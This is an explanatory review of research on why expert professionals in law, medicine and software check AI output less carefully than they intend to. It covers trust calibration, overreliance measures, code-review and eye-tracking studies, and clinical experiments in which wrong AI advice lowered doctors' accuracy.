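# Why expert professionals check AI output less carefully than they intend to

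## What is well-calibrated trust in AI, and how is it measured?

Lawyers, doctors and programmers now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to draft court filings, suggest diagnoses and write code. Their professions expect them to check work before relying on it, and the person who signs the filing or the chart is responsible for its mistakes. Hospitals, law firms and regulators rely on that expectation when they allow the use of an imperfect system on condition that a qualified person reviews its output. For more than thirty years, psychologists and engineers have studied how well people do this kind of reviewing, beginning with autopilots and industrial control systems. More recent studies examine language models, which write text or code on request and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT.

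An expert user is someone with professional training and experience in the field the output concerns. A tax lawyer is an expert user of a model's tax advice but a lay user of its medical advice.

### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is a belief or attitude that one can depend on a system's output. Reliance is an observable act, as when a doctor enters the suggested diagnosis or a programmer accepts the suggested function. Verification means checking output against something other than the output itself, such as a source, a test or one's independent judgement, so rereading a paragraph to see whether it sounds right is not verification.

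The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review on which much later work on AI builds. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Drawing on social psychology, they describe how beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Another may doubt the controller but use it because several other tasks need attention.

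Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes good performance from bad. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A lawyer who relies on a model to summarise a contract but not for case citations shows high functional specificity.

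Even well-calibrated trust is an attitude, and people's trust in AI poorly predicts whether they check its output. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found a correlation of .01 between agreeing that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and agreeing that they double-check before acting. The 95% confidence interval ran from −.15 to .17, so a weak link remains possible. The survey used a single item for each measure and did not observe actual checking. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, reports that students used AI heavily despite trusting it little. They doubted it because of invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it partly because it let them avoid the social barriers to asking a human expert.

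Professionals show the same gap. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy regardless of the label. (A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, did not reproduce the lower rating.) A professional can therefore sincerely report low trust in AI and still accept nearly all of its advice.

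### Automation bias and its two errors

The early evidence came from aviation and process control. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Researchers now usually call the first failure overreliance (accepting wrong output) and the second underreliance (rejecting correct output). In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that both terms describe behavior, so a programmer who merges insecure code has overrelied on the tool regardless of how they felt about it.

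Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), who studied airline pilots in simulated flights with electronic cockpit displays, described the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when a radiologist reports a tumour that the software wrongly marked. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture that the software left unmarked.

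*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce, and how often they followed the aid when it was wrong. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Participants followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one person followed none of them.

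These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%. By Lee and See's definition they distrusted it, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. They nonetheless gave more correct responses overall than the unaided group, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the many ordinary events, so an employer who looked only at the total would have considered the aid a success.

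Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed existing studies and concluded that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They linked the bias to attention. Complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated task, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. On this account, an expert can miss an error because their attention is on another task, without holding any false belief about the machine.

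### Three reviewers

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Reviewer A accepts every answer and scores 90. Reviewer B corrects 6 of the 10 errors but overrides 3 right answers, and scores 90 + 6 − 3 = 93. Reviewer C ignores the AI, answers alone and scores 80.

| Reviewer | Final score | Right where the AI was wrong (of 10) | Wrong where the AI was right (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
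| A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 93 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 80 | 8, if C's mistakes fall evenly | 18, on the same assumption |

A caught none of the AI's errors and B caught 60% of them, yet A scored only three points lower, which makes the difference in diligence look small. C scored lowest but may well have been right on more of the AI's errors than anyone else. We can't tell from the score, because C's 80 correct answers could include all ten of those cases or none of them. A fourth reviewer who corrected three errors but changed three right answers to wrong ones would score 90, the same as A, despite behaving quite differently.

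The total also depends on the AI's accuracy. If A and B used an AI that is right in 99 cases out of 100, B would score about 96 to A's 99 while checking exactly as well as before.

### What researchers measure, and what each measure misses

Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right avoids the misleading total. Overreliance is then the share of wrong answers that the reviewer accepts (100% for A, 40% for B), and underreliance is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects (0% for A, about 3% for B). This requires knowing the correct answers in advance, so experimenters often plant the errors. Planted errors show how reviewers behave, but not how often a current model fails. The estimates can also be imprecise because the samples are small. If a reviewer catches six of ten errors, that result is statistically compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 25% to nearly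 90%.

The split has a further weakness. A reviewer who accepts a wrong answer may have been misled by it, or may have held the same wrong view beforehand. To tell these apart, experimenters ask for an answer before the AI's advice appears and then record what changes. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set out the usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer. Neither considers whether moving was wise, so He, Kuiper and Gadiraju add two measures that do:

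- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose B's first answers were the same as C's in the table. B then began with 18 wrong answers where the AI was right and switched on 15 of them, a relative AI reliance of 83%. B began with 8 right answers where the AI was wrong and kept 6, a relative self-reliance of 75%. The switch fraction, 17 of 26 disagreements, combines the 15 switches to a right answer with the 2 switches to a wrong one. None of these measures includes the two cases in which B and the AI independently made the same mistake, which may be the dangerous ones for an expert whose blind spots resemble the model's.

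*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with measures of this kind, 20 of which used the two-step design. Much professional work runs in the other order. A lawyer, for example, opens a finished draft and never writes down what she would have argued without it. Twenty of the experiments also used lay participants or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and that researchers have not yet agreed on which behavioural measure should replace them.

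For numerical judgements, experimenters use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A surveyor who values a house at 300,000, sees an AI estimate of 340,000 and settles on 320,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. This measures how much the advice influenced the surveyor but, like the switch fraction, doesn't show whether that influence was deserved.

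Trust is harder to measure when the output is text. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person may accept one sentence of a model's answer, rewrite another and reject a third, over several rounds of prompting, so there is no single moment of acceptance to record. They suggest comparing drafts with final versions to see how much of the model's wording survives. But this is an imperfect measure of how carefully someone checked, because a person can edit a draft heavily and still miss a false citation, or change little after an hour of checking it in the library.

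Time spent and sources opened come closer to measuring verification itself. Time is easy to log, but a slow reviewer may only be rereading the output, while a specialist can recognise an impossible drug dose in a second. Opening a source is a better sign because it at least takes the reader outside the answer, though a click does not show that the person read the page or asked whether it supported the claim. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report that participants in an earlier question-answering experiment clicked on one or more sources only 22 to 28% of the time. Overreliance in that experiment was still lower when answers came with sources, and Warren and colleagues suspect that merely seeing a credible source partly explains this. In their own fact-checking study of 208 crowd workers, people who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations,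 while people who trusted it less relied on the underlying evidence. Pyae did not find this kind of link between trust and checking, though the participants here were again lay people.

### Why expertise could cut either way

Expertise should help, because checking AI output against one's own judgement only works if that judgement is sound. Some evidence supports this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of clinical studies, cites work in which experts and more self-confident users followed incorrect AI advice less often.

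But experience also teaches people which checks they can safely skip. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. An expert who habitually accepts output that has nearly always been right usually saves time, but has no warning when the output is wrong.

People who are confident in their own judgement run the opposite risk of dismissing good advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make personal finance decisions with an AI adviser whose recommendations were always sound. When the adviser commented on every decision, participants in the top 30% for self-rated financial skill switched to its recommendation 38.2% of the time, against 73.4% for the rest. These self-rated experts needed no credentials. Some of their refusals did no harm, because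 each problem had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already picked the other. But the gap remained when Wolczynski and colleagues controlled for the quality of the initial choice. They also found that the self-rated experts accepted less advice over repeated decisions, and attributed this to the effort of reconciling each recommendation with a view already formed. Credentialed professionals can behave similarly. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which professional forecasters valued algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

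A group of experts can reject good advice and still accept bad advice. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank AI outputs by how much they would rely on them, and counted a first-place ranking as trust. For one model, the group trusted a wrong answer in 49 cases and distrusted a right one in 5.

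## Do experts check AI output less than a junior colleague's work?

Experiments, most of them with programmers, have found either no difference in how much attention people give to AI and human work, or somewhat more attention to the AI's. Records from real software projects are harder to interpret. The experiments don't support the common complaint that a lawyer or doctor accepts from a chatbot what she would never accept from a trainee. That complaint also assumes that seniors check trainees' work thoroughly, which they usually don't.

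### How seniors check juniors' work

Teaching hospitals loosen supervision in stages, as residents show that they can handle a given kind of task. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programmes, distinguishes three levels. In direct supervision, the senior doctor watches the resident with the patient. In indirect supervision, the senior doctor is elsewhere but can step in immediately. In oversight, the senior doctor reviews the care after the resident has given it. Much of the checking happens in conversation. The resident presents the case, and the senior doctor asks questions and decides which findings to confirm at the bedside.

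Those decisions depend heavily on the individual resident. Kennedy and colleagues (2008), in *Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work*, observed and interviewed hospital teaching teams and found that supervisors weighed a trainee's medical knowledge and skill, but also her awareness of her own limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness. A senior who knows that a resident speaks up when unsure can spend most of her checking time on the cases the resident brings to her.

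American lawyers have a duty to supervise, but the rules give little detail on how to do it. States adopt their own versions of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct, in which Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers and Rule 5.3 covers help from nonlawyers, such as paralegals. Under Missouri's version of Rule 5.1, in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules*, a lawyer with direct authority over another must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules. She is responsible for a junior's violation if she ordered or knowingly ratified it, or if she knew of it while she could still limit the damage and failed to act. According to Cognella's textbook chapter *A Lawyer’s Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates*, the ABA does not define reasonable efforts but recommends internal policies on matters such as deadlines,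 conflicts of interest and client funds. A partner who signs a brief has separate duties to the court, but Rule 5.1 does not require her to reread every case that an associate cites.

The ABA's ethics committee applied both rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). It said that how much independent checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task, and it did not tell lawyers to redo the work. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a small batch of contracts and found them accurate need not necessarily read every contract in a large set. Partners reason similarly when they try out a new associate on small matters first.

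In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment about false citations, England's High Court of Justice held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports. It said lawyers have the same duty when a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister has done the research for them. A lawyer who checks AI output less carefully than a trainee's work would therefore fall short of her profession's own standard, although some lawyers who filed invented citations had also failed to check their assistants' drafts. The judgment also describes how a pupil barrister's supervisors must document her progress against a list of competencies and cannot sign her off until she meets them, a process that chatbots don't go through.

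Programmers check each other's work through code review. One programmer submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes, and a colleague reads and comments on it before it joins the shared code. These reviews are usually short. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 35% of the human-written pull requests in its sample from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some reviewers may have read and approved those changes without commenting. Pull requests with a recorded review drew two or three comments on average.

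Reviewers also consider who wrote the change. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries what shapes their initial trust in a person's pull request. The most common answers were the author's track record (78%) and familiarity with that part of the system (73%). Newcomers have neither, and Kovalenko and Bacchelli (2018) found that three open-source communities merged newcomers' changes 12–19% less often than other people's. They found no other difference in how reviewers handled newcomers that held in all three communities. The lower merge rate could reflect weaker code as easily as closer reading.

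### When only the label changes

A junior's draft and a model's draft differ in quality, so a supervisor may have good reason to check one more closely than the other. Experimenters control for quality by showing people the same material attributed to different authors.

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on X-rays, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, though human experts had written all of it. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but physicians with less expertise in the task did not. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate under both labels. If they had checked AI advice less carefully than a colleague's, wrong advice should have reduced their accuracy more under the AI label, and the researchers did not find that. However, these physicians were taking advice on their own diagnosis, which is more like consulting a colleague than signing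 off a trainee's report.

The largest experiment with programmers used a task closer to signing off on work. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. Some saw a revision labelled as human and others saw one labelled as AI. The code was either simple or complex, and the experimenters controlled for whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on how much complexity affected them.

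This design has an advantage over a survey because each participant saw only one label and so had less chance to guess what the experimenters were comparing. A sample of this size can miss a small double standard, but a large one would probably have shown up, and it did not. This evidence suggests that reviewers struggle to judge a wrong change to complicated code regardless of who wrote it.

Reviewers read a change before they accept or reject it, and Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record that reading in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry, and gave each four short Python files to review. People had written all the original code before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed. The experimenters marked some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool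 called CodeForgeAI, and rotated the marks so that some participants saw a given passage marked and others saw it unmarked.

Khojah and colleagues measured how long readers spent on a passage by the total duration of their fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. They measured thoroughness by the length of saccades, the jumps between fixations, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming.

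Participants looked longer at a passage when it carried the AI label. The label added about 5 seconds to roughly 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made no meaningful difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps barely changed (the estimated effect was 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10). Many participants said in interviews that they had read the AI's code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had only read it for longer.

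Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not count how many the participants found, so it's not clear whether the extra time spent looking caught more of them. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used this prompt in their review, five of them purely as a specification to check the code against. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone to comparing the code with a description, which a reviewer could also do with a colleague's work. The unlabelled code was also anonymous. Some participants said they review pull requests less thoroughly when they come from people they know or from senior colleagues, so a trusted colleague's code might have received less attention than either the labelled or the unlabelled code.

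One participant, a test manager, said they trusted AI-written code more than human code and would pay it little attention unless they had time to spare. But eye tracking showed that they spent longer on the two files with AI labels than on the two without. Experts can evidently understate how much they check, as well as overstate it.

Earlier eye-tracking studies had similar results. Khojah and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers scanned supposedly machine-made code changes in the same way as others, but shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. In a 2024 laboratory study, Tang and colleagues asked 28 participants to check and repair code written by a language model, and told only some of them where it came from. Rahman and colleagues, who describe the participants as students, report that those who knew the source put more effort into some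 kinds of validation and performed better. Tang and colleagues also found that participants who weren't told the source often failed to recognise the code as AI-written, and that knowing the source raised participants' workload. This study offers the most encouraging result for labelling AI-written code, although its participants had to repair the code rather than approve someone else's.

None of these experiments used a junior as the human comparison. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) varied the author's seniority and the urgency of the fix, but it reports no results for AI, although a figure caption mentions help from Copilot. In the study, 37 students reviewed six fixes to a Java program, each attributed either to a senior developer paid $100 an hour or to a developer paid $40 an hour. The students accepted 54% of the senior's fixes and 57% of the junior's, judged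 68% and 65% correctly, and spent about seven minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the students looked more at the relevant parts of the program when a fix was attributed to the senior. Students with little professional experience may not have learned to distrust a junior, so working reviewers could behave differently. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that people check work more closely just because a junior's name is on it.

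### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, by contrast, reviewers say they hold AI's work to a clearly stricter standard than people's. Rahman and colleagues asked each of 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Reported judgement | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
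| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is usually enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would approve despite an unresolved doubt, and document it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Would block approval until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The column for human-written code shows that ordinary checking is partial. Fewer than three in ten reviewers said they usually decide by reasoning through the critical cases themselves, and about one in five would let a change through with a note about what they could not verify. The same reviewers describe checking AI-written code more thoroughly, in a way closer to what outsiders imagine always happens.

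*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey of code reviewers, found a difference in the same direction. Respondents rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. For every kind of change, more respondents gave the AI's version a lower rating than the human's than gave it a higher one. The gap was widest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does: 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. Part of this gap comes from the questionnaire, because the AI question always followed the human one and asked specifically about additional human explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship. Experience made no detectable difference to the gap, and Rahman and colleagues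 also found that experience did not predict who trusted AI code less.

Reviewers say they intend to do this, but the experiments provide little evidence that they do. If the 385 participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues had applied the stricter standard that reviewers describe, they should have accepted fewer AI-labelled revisions, including fewer of the wrong ones. The surveys asked about reviewers' general practice, where some may block a doubtful change and return to it the next day, and a single-sitting experiment leaves little room for that. But Khojah and colleagues also found the gap within individuals, who described reading more carefully than the eye tracker recorded.

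### What happens in real projects

Duma and colleagues used records of ordinary work on GitHub to compare 9,616 pull requests from AI agents with 5,574 from people in the same projects. A human visibly took part in the review of 30.1% of the AI's pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The AI's pull requests were slightly more likely to receive a review of some kind, often from another AI agent. The paper also reports that 61% of AI pull requests received no recorded review, but this figure comes from a wider set of projects without a human comparison.

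Human reviewers' comments did differ. On people's pull requests, 94% of human comments responded directly to the change or its author. On the AI's pull requests, 66% did, and another 26% told an AI agent to fix, test or update something. Dividing the comment counts by the number of pull requests gives about 74 direct human responses per 100 human pull requests and 43 per 100 AI ones.

That is the best evidence in these studies that AI work gets less human scrutiny than a colleague's, but it is weak. The count of direct comments includes even remarks like "thanks". Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and a reviewer may read a change closely before telling an agent to fix it. Programmers also use review comments to pass on what they know, and they have less reason to explain a principle to an agent than to a new colleague.

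By another count, AI code gets slightly more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers' conversations ran to 11.8% more rounds when the code was written by AI than when it was written by a person. The average for a person's code was 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. It arises because agents reply to reviewers. Two thirds of the conversations about AI code continued past the human's first review, with the agent taking part. Longer conversations may reflect closer scrutiny, or reviewers may have to say more to get the same result.

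None of these studies compares how the same professional checks a real junior's work and an AI's in ordinary practice. The GitHub comparisons do not match reviewers, and their human authors are not all juniors. There is even less evidence outside software. Medicine has the X-ray experiment. Law has rules that set one standard for both kinds of work, but no measurement of how lawyers apply it.

### The same checks on work that fails differently

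Experts may well check AI output about as closely as they check a person's work, but with habits better suited to checking people's work. One such habit is giving the author the benefit of the doubt. A game developer told Khojah and colleagues that when a person writes strangely complex code, there is probably a reason for it, because the person went to the trouble of writing it. The same code from an AI looked merely strange to this developer. A reviewer who did not know the source, or forgot to consider it, would give both the same benefit of the doubt.

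Another developer in that study thought that routine tests catch the mistakes people tend to make, but that AI-written code might pass them and still be logically wrong. This is one person's impression, but it matches the shift away from tests that Rahman and colleagues found in what reviewers say they need before approving code.

Supervisors also rely on what they know about a junior colleague, and they have no such knowledge of a model. A model has no record of asking for help when a task is beyond its ability. Polished prose suggests care in a junior's draft, but it is little evidence that a model is right. The practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues seem to look for a person to stand in for the author. When they judged AI-written code, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% considered the reputation of the tool. Unclear ownership would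 make 29.3% pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code.

The same spot check can catch an associate's errors more reliably than a model's, even if both make equally many. Suppose that each averages one false citation per brief, and that each brief has 40 citations. The associate makes no errors in nine briefs out of ten, then gets ten citations wrong in the tenth, while the model gets exactly one wrong every time. A partner who checks five citations at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one error in the associate's bad brief, and if she finds one she will check the rest. Her chance of finding the model's error is 12.5%. These numbers are invented, and a real model's errors may cluster too, for instance around an obscure point of law. But a partner who has worked with an associate for a year has some idea which pattern to expect, and she may not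 for a model that its developer updated last month.

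## What happens when clinicians receive wrong AI advice?

A reviewer who doesn't know how a model tends to fail may still recognise a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this most directly in medicine, by giving doctors AI advice that is sometimes wrong and scoring their decisions. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made doctors less accurate. Experience reduced this effect but didn't always eliminate it. But in a large study of skin disease, wrong advice barely changed primary care physicians' accuracy, and in a trial at two Chinese hospitals, researchers found no sign that specialists copied a chatbot's reports.

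### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Radiologists grade mammograms with BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps determine what happens to the patient next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

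| Radiologists | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America. The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in practice. They were much more accurate than their juniors when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but still misgraded more than half of those mammograms. Their 45.5% accuracy is a rough figure because the group had only five people.

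The radiologists gave the wrong grade to about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right, so they were not simply approving every suggestion. A reader who copied all 40 suggestions in the second set would have scored 70%. The percentages in the table imply that the inexperienced readers scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%, so in this experiment even the best group did almost no better than if it had copied every suggestion.

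The fall from 82.3% to 45.5% overstates the harm, because it compares mammograms where the radiologists received correct advice with ones where the advice was misleading. Unaided radiologists would probably have scored in between. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the grades.

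The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Frequent mistakes give radiologists more chances to notice that a system is unreliable, so they might catch a smaller share of the rare mistakes in a real clinic. But rare mistakes do less damage in total. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong, a drop of 37 points on those cases would add less than one wrong grade per 100 mammograms.

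Two other image studies did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were tiny, but this is the clearest case in which experience seems to have fully protected readers.

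The other study, which Sánchez describes, looked at omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the median reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test, so these figures do not measure how many cancers readers miss in ordinary screening.

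### Wrong advice that doctors chose to consult

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Unlike Dratsch's radiologists, who saw a suggestion for every image, these physicians could choose whether to look at the AI's advice. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

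Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the physicians ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

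Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

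These averages appear to include all six cases, although only three contained errors. If so, and if the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was closer to 28 points.

Forty-four physicians were enough to show that the errors did harm, but six cases were too few to show how the harm varies between diseases or between blatant and subtle mistakes. Half the cases contained an error, which is far more than doctors would tolerate in a tool they use daily, and a physician who noticed one error had good reason to suspect the rest of the advice. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that the course did not prevent the harm but cannot show whether it reduced it.

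The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the other group. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, suggests that such help can be small. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice helped the physicians in Pakistan as little, most of the 14-point difference came from the harm done by wrong advice, but the two trials used different cases and doctors.

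### Physicians who could have learned from their patients

Doctors who work through written cases don't find out whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians feedback after every decision, but the physicians still did not realize that the AI was wrong.

Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians online and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as having either high or low sensitivity to the drug. The physicians saw 60 patients, 30 with each label. For each patient, they read the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

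In both experiments, the patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between these two rates, so the correct rating was 50 for both kinds of patient. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

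In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug much more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label, and this distorted the evidence they saw. The table shows what an average physician would have seen. Vinas and colleagues report the treatment rates and the ratings, and the numbers of recoveries are calculated from the recovery rates.

| Average per physician | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
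|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated (of 30) | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Treated patients who recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Patients left untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

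In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the others. This difference arose only because the physician had treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, but a physician who noticed it would have concluded that the AI was right. To test the label, she would have had to compare the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often.

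In the second experiment, "highly sensitive" and "low" patients recovered equally often overall, but a physician saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment and only 8 "low" patients. She left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had few chances to see that such patients did just as well without the drug. Physicians who treated more "low" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57). This fits the idea that their choices shaped their beliefs, though Vinas and colleagues caution that their design cannot prove it.

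A physician may not have learned much from 60 patients. In the first experiment, she treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the two groups' recovery rates. If she initially believed the label, her patients' results gave her no decisive reason to stop. Nobody told participants whether the system had passed any tests, and Vinas and colleagues think most probably assumed it had.

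The physicians' errors in the second experiment are harder to excuse. An average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered at the same rate apart from chance. That should have ruled out a very effective drug, yet the average effectiveness ratings under the two labels were 68 and 47. Some physicians may have reported the 70% recovery rate among treated patients and ignored how many would have recovered without the drug. This would explain the high ratings, but not the gap between the two labels.

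In the first experiment, physicians also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Here too, stated trust was a poor predictor of reliance, since physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels detectably more often.

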